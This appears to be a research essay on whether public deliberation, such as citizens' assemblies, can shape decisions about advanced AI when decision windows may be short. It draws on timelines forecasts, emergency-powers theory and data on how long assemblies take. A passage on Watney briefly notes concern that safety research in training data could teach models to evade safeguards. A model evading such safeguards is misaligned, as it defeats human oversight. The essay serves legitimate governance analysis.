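# Public Deliberation and Short AI Timelines: Can Citizens Have a Say When Decisions Take Weeks?

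## Deliberation, short timelines and the objection from speed

Public deliberation is structured discussion in which people learn about an issue, weigh reasons and reach a judgement together. Its best-known form is the citizens' assembly. Organisers choose a group by lottery so that it resembles the wider population, give it time and evidence, and ask it for recommendations. Smaller versions are called citizens' juries or panels. Governments and companies also run public consultations, which collect people's views but don't always ask them to discuss the question with one another.

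The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is a typical case. Its members turned a long-term target for cutting emissions into concrete policy proposals, which meant discussing social justice and which burdens were acceptable. Expertise alone doesn't settle such questions. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post by a supporter of assemblies, uses the convention to illustrate what these bodies do best, which is to work out what a society values and how much risk it will bear to pursue it.

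Supporters hope public deliberation will add considered judgement and legitimacy to decisions. Members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and each other's reasons before they answer, whereas a poll records the opinions people already hold on a handful of questions, and its results can shift with the wording. Officials also have a better claim to obedience when they act within limits that the public helped set. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide and points to growing evidence that they depolarise opinion and build trust. It also calls them "resource-intensive, slow, and hard to scale", a concession that carries some weight because it comes from an advocate. An assembly usually takes months, which is tolerable when the question will still be open next year, but some choices about advanced AI may not stay open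 that long.

### Short timelines

AI "timelines" are estimates of how long it will be before AI transforms society. People with short timelines expect this within a few years. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human team in the world and no AI. The update put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

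Others who take the possibility seriously are less sure of the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Earlier in 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years and about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. He thinks the lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to spread probability over a wide range of dates.

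Much of this argument relies on the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer tasks and showed that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. If time horizons doubled every four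 months, they would roughly triple during a six-month citizens' assembly. Members who learned about the state of AI in the first session would be making recommendations about rather different systems by the last.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people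 used for comparison are closer to new hires than to somebody who knows the project.

How far the trend applies to ordinary work is disputed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Tenfold increases in the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

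*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) poses a harder challenge. It compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI saw on its own work and 41 times what Google saw. OpenAI's internal figure was also growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. METR's own newer tests also suggest that models struggle with work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

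People who doubt rapid AI progress, however, have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. It seems fair to treat transformative AI within a few years as a real possibility, though nobody can confidently say when it will arrive, and the objection from speed requires only that possibility.

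The objection from speed also depends on how long people will have to make particular decisions about powerful AI. Short timelines only concern how soon it arrives. Someone who expects transformative AI in two years could still think that most of the important choices will unfold over many months, which is enough time for an assembly or even several, while someone who expects it in 2045 could think that the important choices will be made within a week once it comes.

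### Crunch time and the decision window

People usually call a hurried period of this kind "crunch time". The most careful treatment of the term, Rose Hadshar's *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023), starts from the set of all decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out. Some matter more than others, and some are easier to influence, depending on who is trying and whom they know. Nobody can influence past decisions, and nobody knows how the rest are distributed over the future. People use "crunch time" to mean a period in which many of the most important decisions fall close together.

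She is fairly sceptical about how informative the label "crunch time" is. It could cover a day or five years, and one decision by one actor or thousands of decisions by thousands of actors, which are very different situations. Important decisions might also cluster in several separate periods, with government officials and laboratory staff facing theirs at different times. The most important decisions might already have been made, or human influence might decline gradually without a peak, and in some of these cases there would be no crunch time.

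A reader's comment under Hadshar's post illustrates the range of candidate decisions, including whether to release a particular model on a particular day (the example is ChatGPT on 30 November 2022), whether to reveal that a capability exists, what to do when an AI system behaves badly, and what laws to pass. A manager can make the first decision in an afternoon. Legislation generally takes far longer, so an assembly lasting months might well fit within the process.

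When asking whether citizens can deliberate in time, it is useful to consider each decision separately. Each has a window, which runs from when people learn that a choice must be made until nobody can change it. The window is longer for people who learn of the choice earlier. Hadshar notes that key information may be private to an AI laboratory, and that a crunch time known to only one laboratory differs from one that most of the world can see. If a company's staff learn of a dangerous capability in March, the public hears of it in May and the company commits itself in June, the company's window is three months and the public's is one.

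Even when an AI company lets outsiders examine its work, much of the evidence can stay private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions still leave a citizens' assembly or a parliament with less information than the company has, and they will probably get it later.

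### The objection in steps

The objection from speed runs as follows.

1. The decisive choices about advanced AI fall in short decision windows, of days or weeks.
2. Public deliberation takes longer than such a window.
3. Deliberation has to happen inside the window in order to count.
4. So public deliberation cannot shape the decisive choices.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Premise 1, about short windows, is a claim about the future, and Hadshar's account leaves it open, since it is true in some of her patterns and false in others. In a weaker form of the premise, only some of the decisive choices fall in short windows, and the argument then rules out public involvement only in those.

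Premise 2 compares the length of the window with the time that the whole deliberative process takes. That process includes recruiting members, briefing them, letting them talk, drafting recommendations, and then uptake, meaning what the responsible authority does with the recommendations and how long it takes. An assembly that reports on the last day of the window has still missed it if officials need a month to respond. Premise 3 looks almost too obvious to state, which is perhaps why people who raise the objection tend to leave it out.

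Some supporters of deliberation take the objection from speed seriously. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* divides the work an assembly might do on AI into four jobs, and its author concedes much of the objection for two of them. The author considers assemblies a bad fit for diagnosing a technical incident, partly because incidents need rapid analysis, and grants that "in an emergency there may be little time for deliberation" when choosing a response. The other two jobs, setting out values beforehand and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, avoid the problem because neither has to happen during the emergency.

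Time is only one of the obstacles the post identifies to assemblies diagnosing incidents. Even a faster assembly would tend to lack the specialised knowledge, and sharing technical details with a large group could still create hazards.

A blunter version appears in another comment under Hadshar's post, which quotes a character from the television series *Babylon 5*: "The avalanche has already started. It is too late for the pebbles to vote."

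### Where the replies aim

The four main replies attack different premises, and so they need different evidence.

Two of them deny premise 3, that deliberation must happen inside the window. The first is to agree on standing principles, which are rules or priorities settled before a crisis that officials or companies are expected to act within during it. The post on AI assemblies proposes this for emergencies. An assembly meets in advance and helps set the limits on emergency action, and officials then move as fast as they must within those limits. Hadshar similarly hopes that actors will keep "plans in drawers" for various high-impact events, although she doesn't say that the public should write them.

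The second is the trigger, or if-then commitment, which requires a stated action once a condition agreed in advance is met. For example, a trigger might require a company to stop training a model once a test shows that it has a given dangerous ability. Officials applying a principle, such as putting public safety ahead of commercial advantage, would still have to judge what it meant at the time. A trigger leaves less to judge, but somebody has to foresee the right condition. In both cases the deliberation is over before the urgent decision arises, and this reply to the objection works only if the results still bind people under pressure.

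Ord gives a reason for starting early that applies to both. He argues that the uncertainty about timelines is unlikely to clear up until events are upon us, when it will be too late for "all but the most knee-jerk responses".

Using AI to speed up deliberation challenges premise 2, that deliberation takes longer than the window. In AI-mediated deliberation, people still discuss the question themselves, while an AI system interviews them, facilitates, summarises or drafts common positions. A more radical version uses AI representatives, agents that are given a person's views and then deliberate in that person's place. A standing assembly is permanent, so it saves the time needed to set up a new assembly for each question, and it doesn't require AI.

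DemocracyNext reports that technologists, practitioners and funders all make much the same pitch, that AI can make deliberation cheaper and faster. It agrees that carefully designed AI can help, but warns that these efficiencies could undermine the purpose of deliberation. It holds that assemblies are "not decision-making machines" whose only worth is in their recommendations. This matters for testing the reply, because a process could fit inside the window yet no longer give people the time with evidence and with one another that made its conclusions worth having.

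The last reply is to make the decision wait. It challenges premise 1, that the windows are short, by arguing that companies and governments can lengthen them. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing of frontier development, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, and concludes that "We need more time." They want the delay mainly out of concern that companies do not yet know how to make such systems safe, not to allow public deliberation. But a pause long enough for safety research could also be long enough for an assembly, if somebody has the power to impose the pause and convenes the assembly during it.

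## Arguments about who should decide when time is short

Even before AI became a concern, lawyers and political theorists had long argued over whether parliaments, courts and citizens should give way to presidents and ministers when events move fast. They mostly had war and terrorism in mind, but much of their argument also applies to citizens' assemblies, which usually have less authority than legislatures and no permanent procedures for acting quickly.

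### The case for leaving it to the executive

William Scheuerman's 2004 book *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, as summarised by Rhuthmos, explains why power tends to shift towards executives. The people who designed liberal democracies meant the executive to act quickly and legislatures and courts to take their time. Social and technological change has since sped up, so more problems seem to need a quick answer. Only the executive can readily give one, so power moves there even if nobody decided that it should.

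According to *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* (Saward, 2015), Scheuerman wants to resist this shift and considers reforms that include giving legislatures and citizens more capacity to deliberate and decide. He returned to the subject in *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024), which examines the assumptions about time behind checks and balances. His work supports the claim that deliberation lags behind events, but not the conclusion that citizens should stay out.

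Saward thinks even the claim about lag is too sweeping. Governments may be able to regulate fast-moving investment decisions yet find population ageing and global warming very hard to handle, though both unfold over decades. He concludes that we can't generalize from the speed of a problem to a state's ability to steer it. He also distinguishes how fast politicians act from how fast they appear to act. A mayor may promise an immediate response and then consult widely behind the scenes. The same could be true of an AI company that announces it must decide this week, so the announcement isn't good evidence of when the choice will become irreversible.

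The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further than Scheuerman, arguing in *Terror in the Balance* that Congress and the courts should largely defer to the president in war and emergencies. *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, a blog post on the book, summarises their reasons. They think the executive is on average more competent at national security and can act faster, and that when it does go wrong, there is little reason to expect judges or legislators who step in to improve matters. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, they add that democratic failure (roughly, the political process failing people it ought to protect) is no more likely in emergencies than in normal times, but that courts are in a worse position to correct it during emergencies.

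Critics have doubted whether governments behave as the theory requires. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference* questions whether a model of rational actors applies to real politics. Even if governments make mistakes equally often in calm times and crises, checks may be more valuable in a crisis. Suppose a government gets one important decision in twenty badly wrong in both, but a bad mistake does ten times the damage in a crisis. The expected damage per decision is then ten times higher, so a check that would be too much trouble in calm times may be worthwhile. Posner and Vermeule can answer that a check is worth having only if it improves decisions, so the argument depends on competence.

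The argument that experts should decide because they are more competent is fairly convincing for some questions and weak for others. A team of security specialists would probably contain a dangerous AI system better than 150 citizens picked by lottery would. The specialists have no such advantage in judging how much risk the public should bear to speed up medical research.

It is also unclear whom this argument favours when the emergency concerns AI. The best-informed party may be a company, as the redactions in METR's review of Anthropic suggested. Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president, and an argument about how often democratic governments fail gives no reason to defer to a firm.

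Vermeule (2008) says that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and suggests asking whether they gain more than a rational legislature would give them if it revised its view of the risk as evidence came in. By that standard, the shift of power that Scheuerman describes doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. To judge it, somebody would have to define a reasonable grant of power, which is easier to do before an emergency than during one.

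### Thinking before the emergency

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry argues against the assumption that people must choose between thinking and acting. She holds that people in emergencies do think, in a form that others fail to recognise, by relying on habits they can choose and practise beforehand. Hadfield's (2011) review of the book, also titled *Thinking in an Emergency*, explains that Scarry often treats laws, protocols and procedures as such habits. A group deliberates over them when it has time, and they narrow what its members will do when there is no time to talk. In *To paraphrase Dr Johnson*, Scarry says that governments often make false claims of urgency, and that thinking and emergency action are "deeply compatible".

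The legal scholar Stephen Holmes recalls in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) how two nurses came to give his daughter a blood transfusion while she lay in a coma after a fall. One read the blood type off the bag and the other read it off her file. Then they swapped and read both again, as their script required. In *Rules for Calamity and Crisis*, a shorter version of the article in Daily News Egypt, he says the main reason for such scripts is that people in a crisis make predictable, avoidable mistakes. The second reading takes seconds, and the nurses didn't have to debate at the bedside whether it was worth doing.

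Some of the rules Scarry admires exist to slow people down, such as the steps the US Constitution requires before the country goes to war. She answers the complaint that persuading Congress and the public takes too long by saying, "That is precisely what the Constitution intended." Nuclear weapons bypassed those steps. According to Hadfield's summary, all eight nuclear powers had left control of the weapons to a president or prime minister. In a 2018 interview, Scarry attributed this to the weapons' design, which requires only a tiny number of people to launch them.

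If she is right, the short decision window came with a technology that people had chosen to build, and that choice largely settled who would take part in later decisions. Handing most of an AI company's research to AI systems might shorten later windows in much the same way. Citizens who had a say in whether to do that would have influenced the later decisions, even if they took no part in them.

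The weakness in Scarry's position is that some emergencies are new. Nurses know what a transfusion is and how it goes wrong. But when governments imposed lockdowns in 2020, Abiri and Guidi argue in *The Pandemic Constitution*, judges had no recent precedents to guide them and reacted "incoherently and ineffectively". Abiri and Guidi sensibly want a set of constitutional tools ready for the next pandemic, but they had already seen one, whereas nobody has yet lived through the arrival of transformative AI.

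Rules about a technology can also go out of date before anyone uses them. Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives an example in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Two or three years ago, Watney writes, the consensus in AI safety was to include safety research in models' training data so that they would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because it can teach models how to evade the safeguards it describes. A public body that had turned the old advice into a fixed rule would now be enforcing a mistake. This is a reason for citizens to settle values and the limits of authority in advance, and to leave technical detail open.

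### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a design for emergency powers that accepts the need for speed but makes the powers harder to keep over time. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and feared that each new attack would add another layer of permanent repressive law. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) would let the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting and at most two weeks if it isn't. The powers then lapse unless a majority approves extending them for two or three months. Each later renewal lasts two months and needs a bigger majority than the last, up to 80%. Ackerman calls this the "supermajoritarian escalator".

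Take a legislature of 100 members that is sitting when the attack comes. Everybody votes, and the first approval lasts two months.

| Time since the emergency began | Votes needed to continue | Votes against that would end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week | None: the executive acts alone | None |
| After one week | 51 | 50 |
| After about two months | 60 | 41 |
| After about four months | 70 | 31 |
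| After about six months, and every two months from then on | 80 | 21 |

Ackerman imagines members voting 79 to 21 at the last stage to continue the emergency, which ends anyway, a little over six months after it began. If the executive had used its full two weeks and the first approval had lasted three months, the same vote would have come at about seven and a half months.

After the emergency lapses, the threshold comes down as slowly as it went up. A new emergency needs 80 votes for the first two months, 70 for the next two, and 60 for the two after that. After six months, a simple majority is enough again. Without this rule, a government could let its powers expire and declare a new emergency days later.

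The escalator is supposed to change behaviour from the first day. A president who will need the opposition's votes in four months has a reason to use the powers sparingly now. Members who supported the emergency at first can vote against it later without looking weak. Because the government would also be tempted to hide embarrassing facts, Ackerman gives opposition parties a majority of seats on the oversight committees, which get complete and immediate access to documents. The committees report to the other members before every renewal vote, in secret if necessary.

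South Africa has a simpler version, in which a majority can start an emergency and extend it once, but each further extension of up to three months needs 60%. Ackerman calls it a breakthrough but worries that 60% is too low for the final threshold. In the 1999 election the African National Congress won 266 of 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any votes from other parties. A further threshold of 70% would have required 280 votes, 14 of them from other parties.

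Ackerman's scheme only partly answers the objection from speed. It restrains powers that continue over time, such as detention, and would also restrain an order that stops a company from training AI models. It does nothing about an irreversible act on the third day, because the first vote comes at the end of the first week. Ackerman also limits his argument to terrorism, which he thinks doesn't threaten the existence of established Western democracies. He concedes that a blank cheque for the executive may be a plausible response to a threat that did. People who expect AI to endanger everyone can't simply borrow his design, because it isn't meant for emergencies of that kind.

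He thinks written limits on emergency powers work only if the executive has to keep asking another body for consent, and this is his most useful point for assemblies. A constitution can list the conditions for an emergency and the powers that go with it, but he expects a determined president to find lawyers who will stretch the text, and a frightened public to side with the president. An assembly that writes principles for a crisis and then disbands has produced only a text of this kind. The legislature, a court or a reconvened assembly would need the power to refuse when officials ask to keep using emergency powers.

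### Which of an assembly's tasks have to be fast

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August 2026 forum post by an author writing as Xiyue, considers four tasks for an assembly. The speed objection rules out diagnosing a technical incident and about half of the work of choosing an emergency response. It leaves most of the other two tasks, stating values and reviewing conduct afterwards.

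Little is lost if a citizens' assembly can't diagnose what went wrong, since even a quick assembly would be the wrong body for that. Watney wants an AI counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates accidents, to reconstruct what happened and why. An assembly could later work from its findings.

Choosing a response involves deciding which courses of action are permissible and picking one on the day. An assembly will generally be too late to pick one, but it can help decide beforehand what is permissible, as Xiyue proposes. It then has to decide how strict to make the limits. "Never disconnect a hospital's computers" is clear but might forbid the only response that would work against an unforeseen threat, while "Act proportionately" would permit almost anything. Ackerman's combination of limits with repeated consent eases the problem, because the people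 who grant consent can take account of what has happened.

Xiyue considers slowness an asset when an assembly is stating values. Although this work takes place outside the emergency, it has to start early enough to finish before officials need the values. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay by an advocate of global deliberation, shows how short timelines can limit it. With a few years available, the author would hold face-to-face deliberations in as many countries as possible and finish with a global citizens' assembly. Fearing that there may not be that much time, the author proposes an immediate consultation run mainly online.

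A review checks officials' conduct against the values that a citizens' assembly stated beforehand. Ackerman's proposed constitution requires a similar review by legislators when an emergency ends. The opposition must hold a majority on the inquest, which has to report publicly within a year. A year would also be enough time for most citizens' assemblies to conduct a review.

A more radical proposal relies almost entirely on review. In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) would let officials openly break the law when they think an emergency demands it, then hold them legally liable unless their fellow citizens ratify what they did. Ackerman grants that this keeps bad precedents out of the law, but he objects that once officials make a virtue of lawlessness, they may whip up further panic and make arbitrary rule permanent. The objection seems strong, but it has less force against Xiyue, who uses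 review in addition to legal limits.

Later review can influence officials' conduct during a crisis only if they expect someone to examine it and expect to face consequences for a bad verdict. The verdict must also come while it can still matter, which might not be possible after an irreversible catastrophe. Frequent crises would weaken review too. If a comparable emergency arose every month, eleven more would have begun before the report on the first was due.

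### Will the decisive choices come all at once?

Watney doubts that there will be one decisive moment. He expects "a chaotic, iterative process" in which institutions keep correcting themselves as the facts change, whereas the arguments so far have assumed that the decisive choices fall in short windows. He takes his title from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 considered how people could survive technologies such as nuclear weapons. Von Neumann rejected the grand plans on offer and endorsed only day-to-day or year-to-year measures.

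Watney's examples involve more sudden change than his title suggests. Policy often stays the same for years and then changes quickly, as it did when the launch of Sputnik prompted the United States to create NASA and the research agency DARPA and pass a national education act within a year. He thinks one or more such moments are possible, if not likely, for AI in the coming years, perhaps after a major cyber attack or proof that a company's internal systems were misbehaving. Legislators will then use whatever is ready, so he wants vetted proposals prepared in advance. A year is long enough for an assembly to meet, and if one had already reported, its recommendations would be available from the first day.

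The nuclear history he draws on includes both slow and fast decisions. Governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric tests, but he notes that on at least two occasions everything depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. A long series of decisions can include a few that one person makes alone, and getting most of the others right would have done little to make up for a wrong judgement by either officer.

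In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht places the important choices in the period between artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that does human-level economic work at scale, and superintelligence, which goes well beyond that. He thinks this gap is best measured "in years at least", because companies will be slow to adopt AGI and further progress will need new ideas and more computing power. In that period, governments could decide whether anybody should build superintelligence, who may do so, and under what conditions. Several assemblies could meet in that time.

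Leicht thinks most specific policies for superintelligence written today will miss the point because nobody knows enough about the systems or the risks. By the time people do, mass job losses and international tension may have made politics too volatile for good decisions. This reasoning suggests setting up a standing assembly early and giving it the detailed questions later, although Leicht doesn't make that argument himself. He also says his reasoning is not meant for people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems speeds up the development of the next.

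Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough leads quickly to superintelligence, while governments and other institutions still look much as they do now. This path matters most for the objection that public deliberation is too slow. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first drives growth across many industries, and people learn by trial and error to live with capable AI agents before the intelligence explosion begins. On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information and coordinate, which may make large-scale deliberation feasible. A citizens' assembly designed for today's conditions would be too slow on the first path and would have time to learn on the second. On the third, it might be replaced by the larger-scale deliberation that AI makes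 possible.

Forethought doubts that planners should concentrate on the silent path, because technologies rarely advance in great leaps and current AI already seems close to the kind that could transform other things first. But Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance of a self-improvement loop starting within 12 to 24 months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that hard-to-reverse decisions would come in quick succession.

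As a crude estimate, if a century of progress took five years, events would move twenty times as fast. A question that would have stayed open for five years would stay open for three months, and a six-month window would shrink to nine days. Decision windows may not shrink that much, because building factories and passing laws would still take time. Even at that pace, people would face many decisions, spread over years, and some of the most important would come before the acceleration started, including whether to let AI take over the research at all.

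So the strong form of premise 1, that all the decisive choices fall within days or weeks, looks doubtful on all of these accounts except perhaps the silent explosion. The weaker form, that some of them do, is hard to deny. Forethought suggests that people who expect a silent explosion might prepare for a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period.

None of these writers has measured how long anything takes. Ackerman's figures of one week and two months are proposals for a constitution, and Leicht's "years" is a hedged guess. In *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal on how democracies cope with a faster society, Van Kersbergen complains that the theory of social acceleration "lacks causal and empirical precision". Reasoning alone can show that somebody must diagnose an incident while it is happening and that citizens can state their values beforehand. Finding out whether stating them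 takes six months or six days, and how many days officials would have in a crisis, requires looking at what assemblies, companies and governments have done.

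## How long citizen deliberation takes and what is lost when it is shortened

The largest collection of records on how long public deliberation takes comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. It covers 289 processes held between 1986 and October 2019. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė analysed these records and found that participants met for an average of 3.7 full days, spread over 6.6 weeks.

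Preparation usually took longer than that. Organisers have to write briefing materials, find speakers and plan the sessions. Among the 98 cases with data, this work took at least five weeks in 98% and 12 weeks or more in 48%. Recruiting members by lottery generally took three to eight weeks, though organisers could do it at the same time. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė estimated that the whole process, up to the last meeting, usually took six to seven months.

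Some of that time is probably unnecessary. Twelve weeks of preparation, eight of recruitment and 6.6 of meetings take about six months if done one after another. An organiser who recruited members while preparing the materials would finish in a little over four months.

The averages also combine very different kinds of event. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, breaks them down by type:

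| Type | Average number of people | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Recommendations |
| Citizens' initiative review | 22 | 4.4 | Consecutive days | A statement of key facts about a ballot measure |
| Citizens' council | 15 | 1.7 | 1 week | Recommendations |
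| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Consecutive days | A survey of opinions and how they changed |

The 47-week figure for a full citizens' assembly comes from only six cases, all in Canada or Ireland, and most of them dealt with constitutions or electoral systems. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 covered five subjects, so its length is a poor guide to how long one question needs. Česnulaitytė also classified five events as juries, though they were called citizens' assemblies, because their design was closer to a jury's. A citizens' assembly planned by a government therefore won't necessarily take a year.

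The OECD included a process only if a public authority had commissioned it, the organisers had chosen members at random and matched them to the population, and members had deliberated face to face for at least a day. The last condition excludes processes that lasted only an evening or happened online. Česnulaitytė adds in *Key trends* that the collection isn't representative of all the cases in a country. Of the 289 processes, 282 took place in OECD countries, and the other seven were deliberative polls.

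Few of these organisers had much reason to hurry, which is a bigger problem for testing the objection from speed. The most common subjects were urban planning, health and the environment. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce advice from the Kettering Foundation, an American research foundation, that an issue is unsuitable for public deliberation if it "requires an immediate response". Because the OECD's figures come mostly from organisers who had time, they don't establish how long organisers would need in a crisis.

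### Where the months go

The months go on four stages: securing a mandate and designing the process, recruiting members, holding the meetings, and uptake.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, regularly convenes panels of about 150 people drawn from all 27 member states. Its most recent panel finished on 22 November 2026. The Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* describes "a three-months long work of deliberation" that ended with 23 recommendations. Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for citizen participation, reports in *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026) that recruiters knocked on doors from 22 May to 7 June and that members then met over three weekends, starting on 18 September.

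The panel therefore took six months from the start of door-to-door recruitment to the last session. Almost four of those months passed before the members first met. The three weekends fell within a little over nine weeks, and the members spent at most nine days in session.

The Commission kept to much the same timetable for its panel on emergency preparedness, which met on three weekends between 20 March and 24 May 2026 (European Commission, *Building a resilient Europe*). The panel made 20 recommendations on how the EU should prevent and respond to crises (European Commission, *Commission receives 20 citizens' recommendations to strengthen emergency preparedness in the EU*, 2026). A panel on this timetable could help to prepare for an emergency involving AI, but it couldn't advise during one that lasted two weeks.

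About nine months passed between recruitment for an earlier panel, on fairness between generations, and the non-binding Commission strategy that drew on its recommendations. Mehr Demokratie's *Treating all generations fairly* says that recruiters finished choosing the members in June 2025 and that the panel adopted its recommendations on 16 November. The Commission published its strategy less than four months later, in early March 2026.

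A rough timetable for a one-off assembly that starts from nothing has to combine several sources. DemocracyNext allows at least two months to secure a commitment and design the process, and says the lottery can take another two. The meetings would take about a month and a half if they matched the OECD's average. According to *Preparing your authority for a citizens' assembly* (Smith, 2024), authorities now often promise a first response around three months after the assembly ends.

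| Stage | One-off assembly | The same with no meetings at all | Standing assembly with a standing mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment and design | 2 months | 2 months | 0 |
| Lottery | 2 months | 2 months | 0 |
| Meetings | 1.5 months | 0 | 1.5 months |
| Official response | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 8.5 months | 7 months | 4.5 months |

These are assumptions, and no actual assembly followed this timetable. The stages are also assumed to be consecutive, and running the lottery during the design stage would cut the total to 6.5 months.

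Eliminating the meetings entirely would save only 18% of the time, so AI tools that shorten meetings can't save more than that unless they also speed up the other stages. A standing assembly would save about four months, or 47%, if the authority had also agreed in advance what kinds of question to send it. The process would still take 4.5 months, with officials accounting for two thirds of that time, which is far too long when a decision must be made within days or weeks.

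The official response may also take much longer than three months. In 2014, Melbourne's city council asked 43 residents to advise on its ten-year financial plan. They met six times over four months, and the council then took seven months to reply. With a response that slow, the one-off assembly in the table would take 12.5 months. The council still took the advice seriously, accepting 10 of the 11 recommendations.

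Members of European panels have sometimes waited longer to hear what became of their recommendations. The European Commission's *Citizens help shape the EU's long-term budget* reports that the panel on the budget met between March and May 2025 and that the Commission held a feedback event in February 2026. Missions Publiques' *When Citizens' Recommendations Influence European Policies* describes a similar event that month for a panel on energy efficiency that had met in 2024. Officials may have acted on the advice well before they reported back, so these dates give only an upper limit on how long they took to act.

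Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found data on how often authorities follow a panel's advice for only 55 cases. The authority carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these cases and none in 11%. These figures may overstate how often advice is followed, because an authority that ignored its panel has less reason to record what happened next.

Smith thinks recommendations often fail because nobody prepared the authority to receive them. He mentions an official who learned that an assembly had taken place only when its recommendations arrived. He wants organisers to brief the relevant departments, invite officials to watch the sessions, and name a team to coordinate the response before the assembly begins. His aim is to make assemblies more influential, but the same steps should also make them faster, because officials who have watched four days of discussion shouldn't need a month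 to work out what the members meant.

### Do standing assemblies start faster?

The four-month saving depends on the standing assembly being ready to meet. Antoine Vergne, who advocates government by lottery-selected bodies, argues in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* that such panels can keep up with technological change because they can reconvene very quickly. But he gives no figures for how quickly any panel has reconvened. His main examples are the French climate convention, which met over seven long weekends, and the European Citizens' Panels, whose members now wait months between recruitment and the first session.

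Those European panels show that a permanent programme doesn't guarantee a quick start. The Commission has run many of them, so it already has experienced staff, a settled format and organisations that know how to recruit. But it has no standing membership. It draws 150 new people for each subject, and last summer nearly four months passed between the start of recruitment and the first session.

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has a permanent council of 24 citizens. Its main job is to set the agenda and start separate citizens' panels, which do the deliberating. The council can launch a panel without waiting for a politician to propose one, which could shorten the time needed to get a mandate, but somebody still has to recruit the panel. Česnulaitytė lists a year and a half between the council's first and last meetings and has no data on how many days it met. Neither entry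 shows how soon a panel could begin after an urgent request.

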